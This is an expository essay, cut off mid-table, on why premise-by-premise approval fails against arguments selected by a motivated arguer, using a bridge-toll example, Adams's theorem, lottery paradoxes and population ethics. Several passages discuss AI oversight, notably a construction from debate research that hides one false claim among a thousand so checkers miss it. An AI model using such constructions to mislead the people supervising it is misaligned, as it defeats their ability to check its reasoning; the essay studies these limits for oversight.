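# Adversarially selected arguments whose premises each look acceptable

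## Approving an argument premise by premise

A common way to judge an argument is to consider each premise in turn and ask whether it is acceptable. This method is less reliable when the person presenting the argument chose the conclusion first and then searched for premises the audience would accept. A capable searcher can often find such premises, sometimes even for a false conclusion.

Suppose a construction firm hires an adviser to persuade a town council that a new toll bridge would pay for itself within twenty years. The adviser presents an argument with ten premises, including that traffic across the river will grow by at least 1% a year, that most drivers will accept a toll of two euros, and that interest on the loan will stay below 4%. If all ten are true, the bridge will pay for itself. A council member considers each premise, finds nothing to object to, and is 95% confident in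 each. It is not obvious how confident she should then be that the bridge will pay for itself.

Logicians have exact terms for part of what she has done. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of a valid argument with false premises, in which every toaster is made of gold and anything golden can travel in time, so every toaster can travel in time. A full check therefore has two steps, first the form and then the truth of the premises. An argument that fails the check may still have a true conclusion, and the bridge may pay for itself for reasons the adviser never mentions.

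The council member cannot carry out the second step, because nobody yet knows next decade's traffic. She has only a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. So in practice she asks whether each premise is acceptable, which some theorists of everyday argument consider the right standard. *Socratrees* (2018), a paper on argument software for lay users, lists the criteria that the theorists Blair and Johnson proposed in place of validity and soundness: the audience should be willing to accept the premises, and the premises should be relevant to the conclusion and support it sufficiently. Meeting the first criterion depends more on the audience than on whether the premises are true, so an arguer who knows the audience can choose premises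 it will accept.

In premise-by-premise approval, the council member checks that the argument is valid and then judges whether each premise is acceptable on its own. The procedure does not include checking how the argument came to be in front of her. The adviser has given her a selected argument, meaning one that she sees because it supports a conclusion the arguer fixed in advance. The candidate pool is all the arguments for that conclusion that the adviser could have shown her, and N is its size. She sees one argument from the pool, but not N or the drafts the adviser dropped because a council member would have objected to premise six.

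### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Two more terms help in working out how far an argument should move her. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with 7 to 5 odds of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this form of the theorem the odds ratio rule.

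Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, uses the example of a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start, so the odds that it favours heads are 1 to 1. If one toss lands heads, the likelihood ratio is 2, because that result has a probability of 2/3 if the coin favours heads and 1/3 if it favours tails. The odds become 2 to 1, and the credence that it favours heads rises from 50% to about 67%. Three heads in three tosses would bring the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

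If an observation is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however impressive it looks.

### Why people check premises singly

The first advantage of taking premises one at a time is that it divides the work. The council can send the traffic premise to an engineer and the interest premise to a banker, and neither needs an opinion on whether bridges are good investments. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes reasoning of this form, "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X", and credits it with making assumptions visible so that other people can examine them. Its model case is an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who set out ten propositions that together favour signing up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival)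 and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. A reader who thinks Hanson is wrong can identify which proposition they dispute and what probability he gave it.

Splitting an argument into premises also shows where people disagree. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and assigns a credence to each. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, later gave their own credences for the same premises. They were more confident than the author about the first three and much less confident about the last three. On the fifth, the disempowerment of humanity, they gave 5% where the author had given 40%. Their overall figure was 1%, against 5% in the original version, but those totals alone don't show which premises they disagreed about.

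The third attraction matters most when the arguer is cleverer than the listener. Checking a step is usually easier than finding it, so a weaker reasoner can hope to supervise a stronger one. The purest case is in mathematics. In August 2026 a team of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude took about eleven days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The agents divided the work and checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. Hardly anyone could read the whole proof, but nobody has to, because two independent checking programs have checked it and it rests on Lean's three standard axioms with no gaps.

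Such a checker can be far simpler than whatever produced the proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes the principle that a proof may run to several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small. The Lean documentation describes a procedure for checking proofs from a malicious source, such as an "unaligned AI". The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and the software then replays the submitted proof in isolation from any code that came with it. This leaves the prover no way to exploit the check, so its motives don't affect the result.

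The council member checks the logic as the program does, but she also has to take on trust ten premises that the adviser wrote for the occasion, while the program relies on the same three axioms for every theorem. Her 95% confidence in the traffic growth premise leaves 5% doubt. Similar doubts about all ten premises add up, and the adviser helped decide where they would fall. GiveWell makes a related complaint about its own favourite tool for discussion, saying that when a chain of reasoning depends on guessed quantities, "it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wishes."

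The arguer also chooses how many premises to use. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that this choice can bias the estimate in either direction. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the overall probability unjustifiably. But if the same case is packed into two or three premises, the reader may not notice how many separate things have to be true. An adviser who knows this will prefer the version that suits the client.

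### The hired arguer and the two boxes

*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates an argument written backwards with a well-known parable. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Buyers have only unreliable signs to guide them. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and a shiny surface may count against a box. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond, and only then fills in the reasons above it: box B has a blue stamp, box A is shiny, and box B is lighter. The arguer leaves out any signs that favour box A.

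Yudkowsky argues that once the arguer writes the last line, its connection with the contents of the boxes is fixed, and no reason added above can strengthen it. The line is good evidence about who bid more. It might also carry a little information about the diamond, if owners with a better case are readier to pay for an advocate, but that information would come from the bidding. The parable contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who first lists all the signs on both boxes, then weighs them, and finally writes that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

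The blue stamp is still a fact about box B, and a buyer who hears of it has learned something, though less than the arguer would like. Yudkowsky also warns against using the parable to dismiss any unwelcome argument. He notes that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the Sun is shining, it is probably still daytime.

One reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, objects that everybody argues this way. Its author reports reaching conclusions by intuition and only then looking for a chain of reasoning to support them, and doubts that anyone could argue without a direction. Hanson raised a difficulty for readers in a comment under *The Bottom Line*, asking what would count as evidence that an author wrote the conclusion first.

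The reply seems right about the order of events, which suggests that the order is not the problem. The same author then checks the chain and modifies or discards whatever proves defective. A mathematician with a hunch does the same, and gives up the hunch if every attempted proof fails. The hired arguer differs because no result of the search could change the conclusion. Sometimes the terms of the job make this explicit. In an experiment from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an AI system plays a consultant who argues for an assigned answer while a judge asks questions. Its instructions make winning the primary objective and include the line "You are not allowed to abandon your stance."

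The arguer with the boxes picks signs that favour box B, and a buyer can see that they are only signs. The bridge adviser does the same with whole arguments, picking one from the candidate pool whose conclusion follows strictly from its premises, so it looks much more like proof than the signs do.

### Lies, fallacies and other near relations

A selected argument need not contain a lie. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a law that forbids the arguer to make false statements but does not require the arguer to tell everything. Yudkowsky tosses the coin from the earlier example ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If he picked those three tosses before seeing any results, the credence that the coin favours heads should be 89%. If he always announces every head, the other seven tosses were tails, so the odds drop to 1 to 16 and the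 credence to about 6%.

It does not need a fallacy either, meaning a step that does not follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who infers that John Paul II is a pope because he lives at the Vatican, as every pope does. The premises and the conclusion are all true, but the argument is invalid because people who are not popes could live there too. Training in logic teaches people to catch this kind of error, but it does not help against the bridge adviser, whose logic is valid.

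Some speakers make many weak points and count on nobody having time to answer them all. Those points form what *Socratrees* calls a convergent argument, in which each point supports the conclusion separately, so refuting one leaves the others intact. The adviser's ten premises form a linked argument, in which they support the conclusion only together. The council member therefore needs to find only one false premise to refute the argument, but none of the ten looks false.

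An honest mistake can produce an argument that looks the same. An engineer trying to find out whether the bridge will pay for itself may overestimate traffic and give the council a valid argument with one bad premise. But the engineer's errors can go in either direction, and some would make the bridge look worse than it is. The adviser has no use for errors of that kind, so any errors left in the adviser's finished argument are likely to favour the bridge, even if the adviser never noticed making them.

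The adviser may believe every word. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the rules assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. By the time the speeches began, debaters were already more inclined to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. The effect was about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies, and a third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed only weak signs of it. Still, it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side, and paying ten times as much for accurate answers did not remove it. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of it to the extra work debaters had put into arguments for their own side. Months of work on a client's bridge might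 have a stronger effect than 15 minutes on a randomly assigned side, and the council member learns little about how the argument was selected by asking whether the adviser is sincere.

In this case the logic is valid, no premise looks false, and the arguer may be entirely honest. We still need to know how easily a capable adviser could have found ten acceptable premises for a bridge that will lose money, and how much the council member's approval is worth once she knows the adviser was searching for an argument she would approve. She has observed only that a motivated search turned up an argument she could not fault. The likelihood ratio of that observation depends on how much more often such searches succeed for true conclusions than for false ones.

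## How acceptable premises can support a false conclusion chosen in advance

The council member is 95% confident in each of the adviser's ten premises. Probability theory sets a lower limit on how confident she should then be that the bridge will pay for itself. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, and in a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain deduction around it.

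The theorem holds because if the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false too. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the doubts about each premise, because the sum counts a case twice if two premises fail in it. For the bridge, ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so the council member should be at least 50% confident that it will pay for itself. Twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%, so the theorem no longer sets a minimum above zero.

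The 50% is a minimum, reached in the worst case. There, the plan can go wrong in ten ways, each with a probability of 5%, no two of them ever happen together, and the bridge loses money in every one. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities produces this worst case. If the premises were independent, so that learning whether one was true would not change the probability of the others, the probability that all ten were true would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For twenty independent premises, it would be about 36%. The conclusion can be more probable than these figures, because it may be true even if a premise is false.

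In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine use the theorem to warn that anyone who accepts a 5% doubt about each premise must either use fewer than twenty premises or build some redundancy into the reasoning. Their example of redundancy is a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats and each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all the reports, and the doubts add up to far more than 100%. But the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats holds unless thirty or more of the 629 reports are false. By Adams and Levine's formula, its uncertainty is at most 21%, however the errors are related.

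The adviser's argument has no redundancy, so every doubt counts in full.

### Accepting each item and accepting the list

Approving ten premises one at a time is not the same as approving the whole list, though the council member may feel that it is. A puzzle by the philosopher Henry Kyburg shows why. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) quotes Kyburg's version, which uses a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If high probability is ever enough for accepting a statement, we should accept that ticket 1 will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. But if we may also combine accepted statements, we have to accept that no ticket will win, although we know that one will.

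Kyburg responded by rejecting the rule that joining acceptable statements always gives an acceptable statement. He called insisting on this rule "conjunctivitis". One could instead refuse to accept anything less than certain, but Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Under that standard, for example, the council member could not accept any premise about next decade's traffic.

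The same problem arises without a lottery or any numbers. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) considers a writer who believes every statement in a new book. The writer's earlier books all contained mistakes, so the preface says that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. For example, a book of 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely to be true, has only a 37% chance of containing no error. Makinson tentatively proposed that each belief is rational but the whole collection is not.

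In the later paper, Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule for uncertain reasoning, which people can use within limits if they keep track of how much probability they may lose. Adams's theorem gives the maximum loss. A listener who simply accepts or rejects each premise doesn't keep track of this loss, and after accepting ten premises treats the conclusion as acceptable too.

### When multiplying exaggerates the doubt

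A listener who overapplies this lesson may multiply credences whenever she sees a list of premises, which can be just as misleading. Suppose an inspector checks whether ten steel bars are all the same length by comparing them two at a time. This gives 45 premises of the form "these two bars are equal in length", one for each pair. If each is 90% certain, multiplying gives a probability of less than 1% that they are all true.

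That figure is badly wrong, because the premises support one another. If bar 1 equals bar 2 and bar 2 equals bar 3, bar 1 equals bar 3. If even one bar differs from the rest, at least nine of the 45 comparisons are false, so there cannot be just one false premise. Adams and Levine use the same pattern of premises, and their method gives the conclusion a guaranteed probability of 50%. Under more ordinary assumptions, the conclusion is far more probable. They consider 45 reports with independent errors, each only two-thirds likely to be correct, and assume that every possible pattern of equalities is equally likely at the start. If all 45 reports agree that the items are equal, the remaining uncertainty is at most 2%.

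They call such inferences "deceptively deductive". The reasoning looks like pure logic, but the confidence it deserves depends on an unstated assumption about how the errors are related.

The bridge premises probably support one another too, though less strongly. If the regional economy does well, traffic will grow and drivers will pay the toll more readily. At the extreme, all ten doubts could be about the same possible recession, and the probability that all the premises are true would then be 95%. So when each of the ten premises has a credence of 95%, the probability of the whole list can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. To narrow this down, the council member can estimate how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true, and multiply those figures. This method is exact whether or not the premises are independent, but the figures are harder to estimate.

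An arguer who designs the premises can arrange for the doubts about them never to overlap, which there is no particular reason to expect when people collect premises honestly.

### A lottery argument for any claim

Take a conclusion that the council member finds almost incredible, that the bridge will pay for itself within two years. She gives it a credence of 1%. Now take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, which has nothing to do with the bridge. The adviser offers her these premises:

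- The bridge will pay for itself within two years, or ticket 1 loses.
- The bridge will pay for itself within two years, or ticket 2 loses.
- The same for every other ticket, up to ticket 1,000.
- Some ticket wins.

The argument is valid. Suppose that all the premises are true but the bridge will not pay for itself within two years. Each of the first 1,000 premises can then be true only if its ticket loses, so every ticket loses. This contradicts the last premise, which says that some ticket wins. So if all the premises are true, the bridge must pay for itself within two years.

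Each premise is also highly acceptable. The premise about ticket 1 is false only if the bridge fails to pay and ticket 1 wins. That has a probability of 99% of one in a thousand, or 0.099%, so the council member's credence in the premise should be about 99.9%. The same is true of the other 999 ticket premises, and the last premise is certain. She can go through all 1,001 premises and find no reason to reject any of them.

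Her doubts about the 1,000 premises, at 0.099% each, add up to 99%, so the premises guarantee that the conclusion is at least 1% probable, which is the probability she gave it at the start. This is exactly Adams's worst case, because only one ticket wins and so no two premises can be false together.

The construction works for any claim, so the adviser doesn't need to search a candidate pool or know anything about bridges. With the same lottery, the adviser could argue that the bridge will *not* pay for itself within two years, and each premise would have a credence of 99.999%. If the claim is a contradiction, the first part of each premise can never be true, and the argument becomes Kyburg's original paradox.

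Philosophers have used sets of statements like these for a different purpose. Kyburg's paradox follows from two rules, that one should accept what is highly probable and that one should accept the conjunction of what one accepts. Some philosophers wanted to keep both rules by making an exception for lottery statements. John Pollock's exception covers any statement that belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable statements, meaning a set that cannot all be true but would become consistent if any one member were dropped. In *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Williamson (2006) reply by taking any statement that is very likely but not certain, such as "the council will meet in March". For each ticket, they add the statement that either the council will not meet in March or the ticket loses. All of these statements are highly probable, but they cannot all be true if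 some ticket wins. The exception therefore covers the statement about the council, and the same construction works for every other highly probable statement that is not certain. Douven and Williamson note that Kevin Korb, Pollock and Doris Olin gave similar arguments earlier.

Douven and Williamson then argue that no exception defined purely in terms of logic and probability can work. Suppose there are finitely many equally likely possibilities, and a rule accepts some statement that is less than certain. That statement is false in at least one possibility. Swapping that possibility with any other gives a statement of the same form and probability that is false in the other one, and a purely formal rule has to accept it too. Repeating this for every possibility produces accepted statements that together rule out all the possibilities. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite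 Probability Spaces*, extends the argument to infinitely many possibilities under some further assumptions. A critical reply, *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, accepts Douven and Williamson's case against the particular exceptions but denies that their wider result shows as much as they claim.

If the wider result holds, no formal test will rule out the adviser's lottery argument and still let the council member combine ordinary uncertain premises. She has to consider what the premises are about, which is easy here because lottery tickets don't belong in an explanation of a bridge's finances.

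### Splitting one falsehood into a thousand claims

In a related construction, it is harder to tell that the premises were chosen to reach the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano give it as an example in formal logic in *Debate update*, which comes from a project that tested debate between two parties as a way to supervise AI systems. The arguer has to defend a false claim F, so they pick another claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A then F". In logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, "if A then F" is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false.

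The arguer then defends each of these assertions in the same spirit. To support an assertion X, the arguer picks a new 50% claim B and puts forward two claims:

- If B, then X.
- If "if B then X" is true, then X.

Together, the two premises imply X, because the second is that X follows from the first. There are only three cases to check, depending on how many of the premises are false.

Splitting a true assertion X gives two true claims, because an "if" statement with a true second half is never false. Splitting a false one gives one true claim and one false claim. If B is true, "if B then X" is false, while "if not B then X" is true because its first half is false. If B is false, "if B then X" is true for the same reason, and "if not B then X" is false.

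The number of false claims therefore stays at one. The first round produces one true claim and one false one. The second splits the true claim into two true claims and the false claim into one true and one false, making four in all. After ten rounds, exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false. Someone who is sure that F is false but knows nothing about A, B and the rest should still be 99.9% confident in any particular claim. Checking 50 of them at random finds the false one about 5% of the time, and a checker needs to examine 512 to have an even chance.

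The odd wording of the second claim is necessary. If the arguer supported X with the simpler pair "B" and "if B then X", as in the first round, a false B could add a false claim to a part of the argument that had none. The second claim amounts to "B or X" and its partner to "not B, or X", which are the premises of a two-ticket lottery argument for X. The whole construction is a large lottery built from these small ones. Ten unseen coin tosses, one for each round, would supply all the 50% claims it needs.

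If nobody has looked at the coins, the arguer doesn't know which claim is false either, so questioning the arguer will not reveal it. This is a serious problem for debate as a method of oversight.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for arguments in ordinary language, such as one about a bridge, where claims about coins or lottery tickets would look strange. The arguer picks a subclaim related to the topic that should probably be true if the desired answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest person would say, and be substantial enough that wrongly assuming it would really help the argument. The arguer asserts the subclaim and that the answer follows from it, then defends each assertion in the same way. The bridge adviser might say that the region will widen the approach road by 2035, and that a wider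 road would bring enough traffic to repay the loan. After many repetitions, the arguer is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the false answer follows easily from them.

The recipe does not guarantee an exact number of falsehoods, since a natural argument can contain several errors or an inference that does not quite follow. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments of this type for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The result is therefore good evidence that the recipe works outside formal logic, but weaker evidence about how hard the flaws are to find.

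### Moral principles that cannot all be true

Sometimes the available premises already conflict, so an arguer doesn't have to construct anything. The best-studied example is the mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. A course handout from Pomona College (2021) illustrates it with numbers. World A contains 100 people whose quality of life is 1.0. World A+ contains the same 100 people, just as well off, and 100 others at 0.4, whose lives are still worth living. World B contains 200 people at 0.8.

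Adding people whose lives are worth living, without making anyone worse off, surely doesn't make a world worse, so A+ seems at least as good as A. B seems better than A+ because its total welfare is higher (160 against 140), its average is higher (0.8 against 0.7), and it is more equal. So B is better than A. The same reasoning can be repeated from B, and each round doubles the population and lowers the quality of life by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about 105 million people with a quality of life of roughly 0.01. Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) states it as the claim that for any equal population with very high welfare, there is a better one with very low positive welfare.

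The following four claims cannot all be true: (1) adding worthwhile lives doesn't make a world worse; (2) a more equal world with higher total and average wellbeing is better; (3) "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C; and (4) the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Many people find each of them plausible, and any three can serve as premises of an argument against the fourth. Someone hired to defend the Repugnant Conclusion would present claims 1, 2 and 3. Someone hired to attack transitivity would present claims 1, 2 and 4, and those premises would look just as plausible.

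Adams's theorem limits how confident a listener can consistently be in the claims in such a set. If several claims cannot all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 100%, so with four claims, at least one must have a credence of 75% or less. A listener who feels 90% sure of each of the four is therefore inconsistent. The adviser can push her to reject whichever claim the client chooses by pointing out that her confidence in the other three commits her to being at least 70% sure it is false.

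Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up. Parfit could not accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius lists J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg among those who argued for accepting it. Michael Huemer also accepts it in *In Defence of Repugnance*, calling it a theorem that Parfit proved and then recoiled from. Thomas Hurka suggested that extra people add less value as a population grows. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) explains that for large populations a theory of this kind behaves like one that ranks worlds by average welfare. Such a theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that adding worthwhile lives with below-average welfare can make a world worse. Larry Temkin has questioned whether "better than" is transitive.

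Even an argument's validity can be disputed. In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) argues that some arguments that move along a spectrum of cases, including an important one in population ethics, commit a fallacy. So a listener may have to work hard to tell whether a philosophical argument is valid before she assesses its premises.

One might hope that the conflict comes from a single careless principle or from vague phrases such as "barely worth living". Arrhenius's impossibility theorems make this unlikely. The 2011 version replaces the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion with a condition that is much harder to reject, and proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

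- If two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the difference between excellent lives and barely worthwhile lives for a large enough number of others.
- For a large enough group, it is at least as good for everyone to be at one level as for one person to be slightly above it and all the others below it.
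- There is some number of sufficiently bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
- Whatever population we start from, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

These are informal versions. In the exact versions, Arrhenius replaces expressions like "very high welfare" with numbered levels, so the contradiction doesn't depend on vagueness. Giving up transitivity doesn't remove the problem, because Arrhenius shows in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* how to prove the impossibility theorems without it.

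However, doubts about the five conditions can overlap, just as they can for the bridge, so the conditions are not independent pieces of evidence. For example, someone who denies that adding good lives is harmless has less reason to accept the fourth condition, since adding good lives might then be very bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out eight ways of dealing with the problem and notes that it has been surprisingly hard to avoid the conclusion without accepting something equally counterintuitive. The post *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for …* announced a more recent article in the journal *Utilitas*, in which the 29 economists and philosophers who signed it agree only that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion.

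Unlike the lottery argument, the population paradox has premises that serious people believe for reasons unrelated to the conclusion. It is also less flexible, because an arguer can use it only to attack one of the claims in the set, while a lottery argument can support any conclusion.

### How far "almost any conclusion" holds

The lottery argument proves that, in a formal sense, a capable arguer can support any conclusion with acceptable premises. But 1,001 premises about a lottery would not persuade any town council. The more interesting question is what an arguer can do with a short argument whose premises are all clearly about the subject.

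By Adams's theorem, if the council member gives a conclusion a credence of 1% and her credences are consistent, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99%. Spread evenly over 1,000 premises, that is about 0.1% each, which nobody would notice. With ten premises it is about 10% each, and with three it is 33%, which she should notice if she stops to think. A short argument for something she finds incredible must therefore contain premises she has real doubts about, unless her credences are inconsistent, as they are for many readers of Parfit. The theorem doesn't require her credences to be accurate, so if she is 99% sure of something false, the adviser can use it as a premise.

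An adviser who knows which of a listener's beliefs are false can support a false conclusion with very few premises. Suppose the listener remembers that the last bridge in the region repaid its loan in twelve years, when it actually took thirty. The adviser can start from the twelve-year figure, add that the new bridge will do at least as well, and conclude that it will repay its loan within twelve years. The listener is unlikely to check the first premise because she trusts her own memory, and the adviser may not even have to state it.

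Vague words can also make a false conclusion look supported. Barnes and Christiano describe debaters who made an ambiguous statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited their point. The bridge adviser could use "traffic" to mean all vehicles crossing the river when arguing that traffic will grow, but only those on the new bridge when calculating toll income. A listener who takes the premises one at a time will tend to give each the reading that makes it true. But if the word has to mean the same thing throughout, one of the premises is false, and if it doesn't, the argument is invalid. She will notice this only if she compares the premises with one another, and she can approve each one without doing that.

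Other premises are precise but very hard to check. Nobody can look up traffic levels fifteen years from now, and a forecast of 2% growth may be as hard to refute as one of 1%. If ten such forecasts each slightly favour the bridge, none will look unreasonable, but the total may still be far off. Errors in long technical arguments can also be hard to find, even in mathematics, where, as Barnes and Christiano point out, people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

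A false claim is much harder to argue for when the listener can check it directly. Suppose the adviser wants to show that an existing bridge made a profit last year, but the audited accounts show a loss. No choice of premises will help. A lottery argument for the profit would still have premises with a credence of 99.9% each, but the council member can read the accounts and conclude that one of the premises is false without knowing which.

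An argument can also be safe to accept because its premises can be checked, even if its conclusion cannot. Ten thousand premises, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being false, add only 0.001% to the uncertainty of the conclusion. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can therefore be trustworthy despite its length. The splitting construction also fails against a checker who can verify every premise, because checking all 1,024 claims is certain to reveal the false one.

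The adviser's actual conclusion, that the bridge will pay for itself within twenty years, is much more open to abuse. The council cannot look up the answer, which depends on several quantities that reasonable people estimate differently. The adviser can also decide whether "pay for itself" includes the cost of repairs.

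## How much a selected argument should change a belief

The council member cannot fault the argument for the bridge, but she knows that the adviser went looking for an argument she could not fault. The LessWrong topic page *Filtered Evidence* uses that term for evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The rule for such evidence is to update on the whole event, "this process showed me this", not only on what it showed. So she needs the likelihood ratio for the adviser finding and presenting an argument like this one.

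The Monty Hall problem shows that the same empty room can support different conclusions, depending on how the host chose which door to open. There is money behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* considers three kinds of host. The first always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, tossing a coin if there are two. He has to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, but opens it only half the time if the money is behind door 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 3, and the contestant should switch. The second host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, so the two remaining doors are equally likely. The third opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, so the money is certainly behind door 1 and the contestant should stay.

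In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss an older puzzle of this kind. A jailer will execute two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*. Prisoner *a* asks him to name one of the other two who will die, and he names *c*. If *a* only rules out the possibility that *c* survives, his chance of dying seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But if the jailer chooses at random when he could name either, it is still 2/3. And if *a* knows that the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can, then *a* can be certain he will die, because the jailer would have named *b* unless *b* were the survivor.

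Grünwald and Halpern also show that a listener can safely ignore how a message was chosen only if the message was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. They show that this condition rarely holds. It is unlikely to hold for the bridge adviser, who might cite a forecast of 2% traffic growth. An adviser who had a signed guarantee of toll income would have cited that instead, so the forecast is more likely to be cited if there is no guarantee.

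A listener who misunderstands how evidence was selected can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if everything she hears is true. Zack M. Davis, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), imagines ten thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. About a hundred tosses will be tails, and a reporter could choose to list only those. A listener deciding between this coin and one that lands tails 99% of the time would multiply the odds of the wrong coin by a 200-digit number if she took the list for a fair sample. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because a listener who knew that the reporter lists every tail and nothing else could infer the 9,900 heads and identify the coin correctly.

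If the premises of a valid argument are certain, nothing the arguer left out can count against the conclusion. In Yudkowsky's coin example, by contrast, three true reports of heads could still count against the coin favouring heads. If the council member could verify all ten premises beyond doubt, it wouldn't matter how the adviser chose them, just as it doesn't matter how many failed attempts preceded the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Selection weakens a valid argument only because the listener makes mistakes when she checks it. The more arguments the adviser can try, the more likely it is that one of them has a false premise she will miss.

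### A model of the search

The pass rate is the chance that one candidate argument passes the council member's check. It is t if the conclusion is true and f if it is false. Even t may be well below 1, because many true premises look doubtful to someone who isn't an engineer. If the conclusion is false, every valid argument for it has at least one false premise, so f is the chance that she misses every false premise in an argument.

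Suppose that the N arguments in the candidate pool pass or fail independently, and that the adviser shows her one that passes if there is one. If the conclusion is true, all N fail with probability (1 − t)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − t)^N. The same reasoning applies to a false conclusion, with f in place of t. The likelihood ratio of seeing a passing argument is therefore:

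[1 − (1 − t)^N] / [1 − (1 − f)^N]

Suppose t is 0.2, f is 0.02, and she starts with a credence of 10% in the conclusion, or odds of 1 to 9. If the adviser has only one candidate, the ratio is 10 and her credence rises to 53%. With ten candidates, the adviser finds a passing argument 89% of the time for a true conclusion and 18% of the time for a false one, so the ratio is 4.9 and her credence rises to 35%. With a hundred candidates, the search almost always succeeds for a true conclusion and succeeds 87% of the time for a false one, so the ratio is 1.15 and her credence rises only to 11%. The discount for selection then removes nearly all of the argument's force, even though the argument may be word for word the same as when the adviser had only one candidate.

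The table shows how a stricter check changes the result by comparing f = 0.02 with f = 0.0001. Both cases use t = 0.2 and a starting credence of 10%.

| Candidates (N) | Ratio if f = 0.02 | Credence afterwards | Ratio if f = 0.0001 | Credence afterwards |
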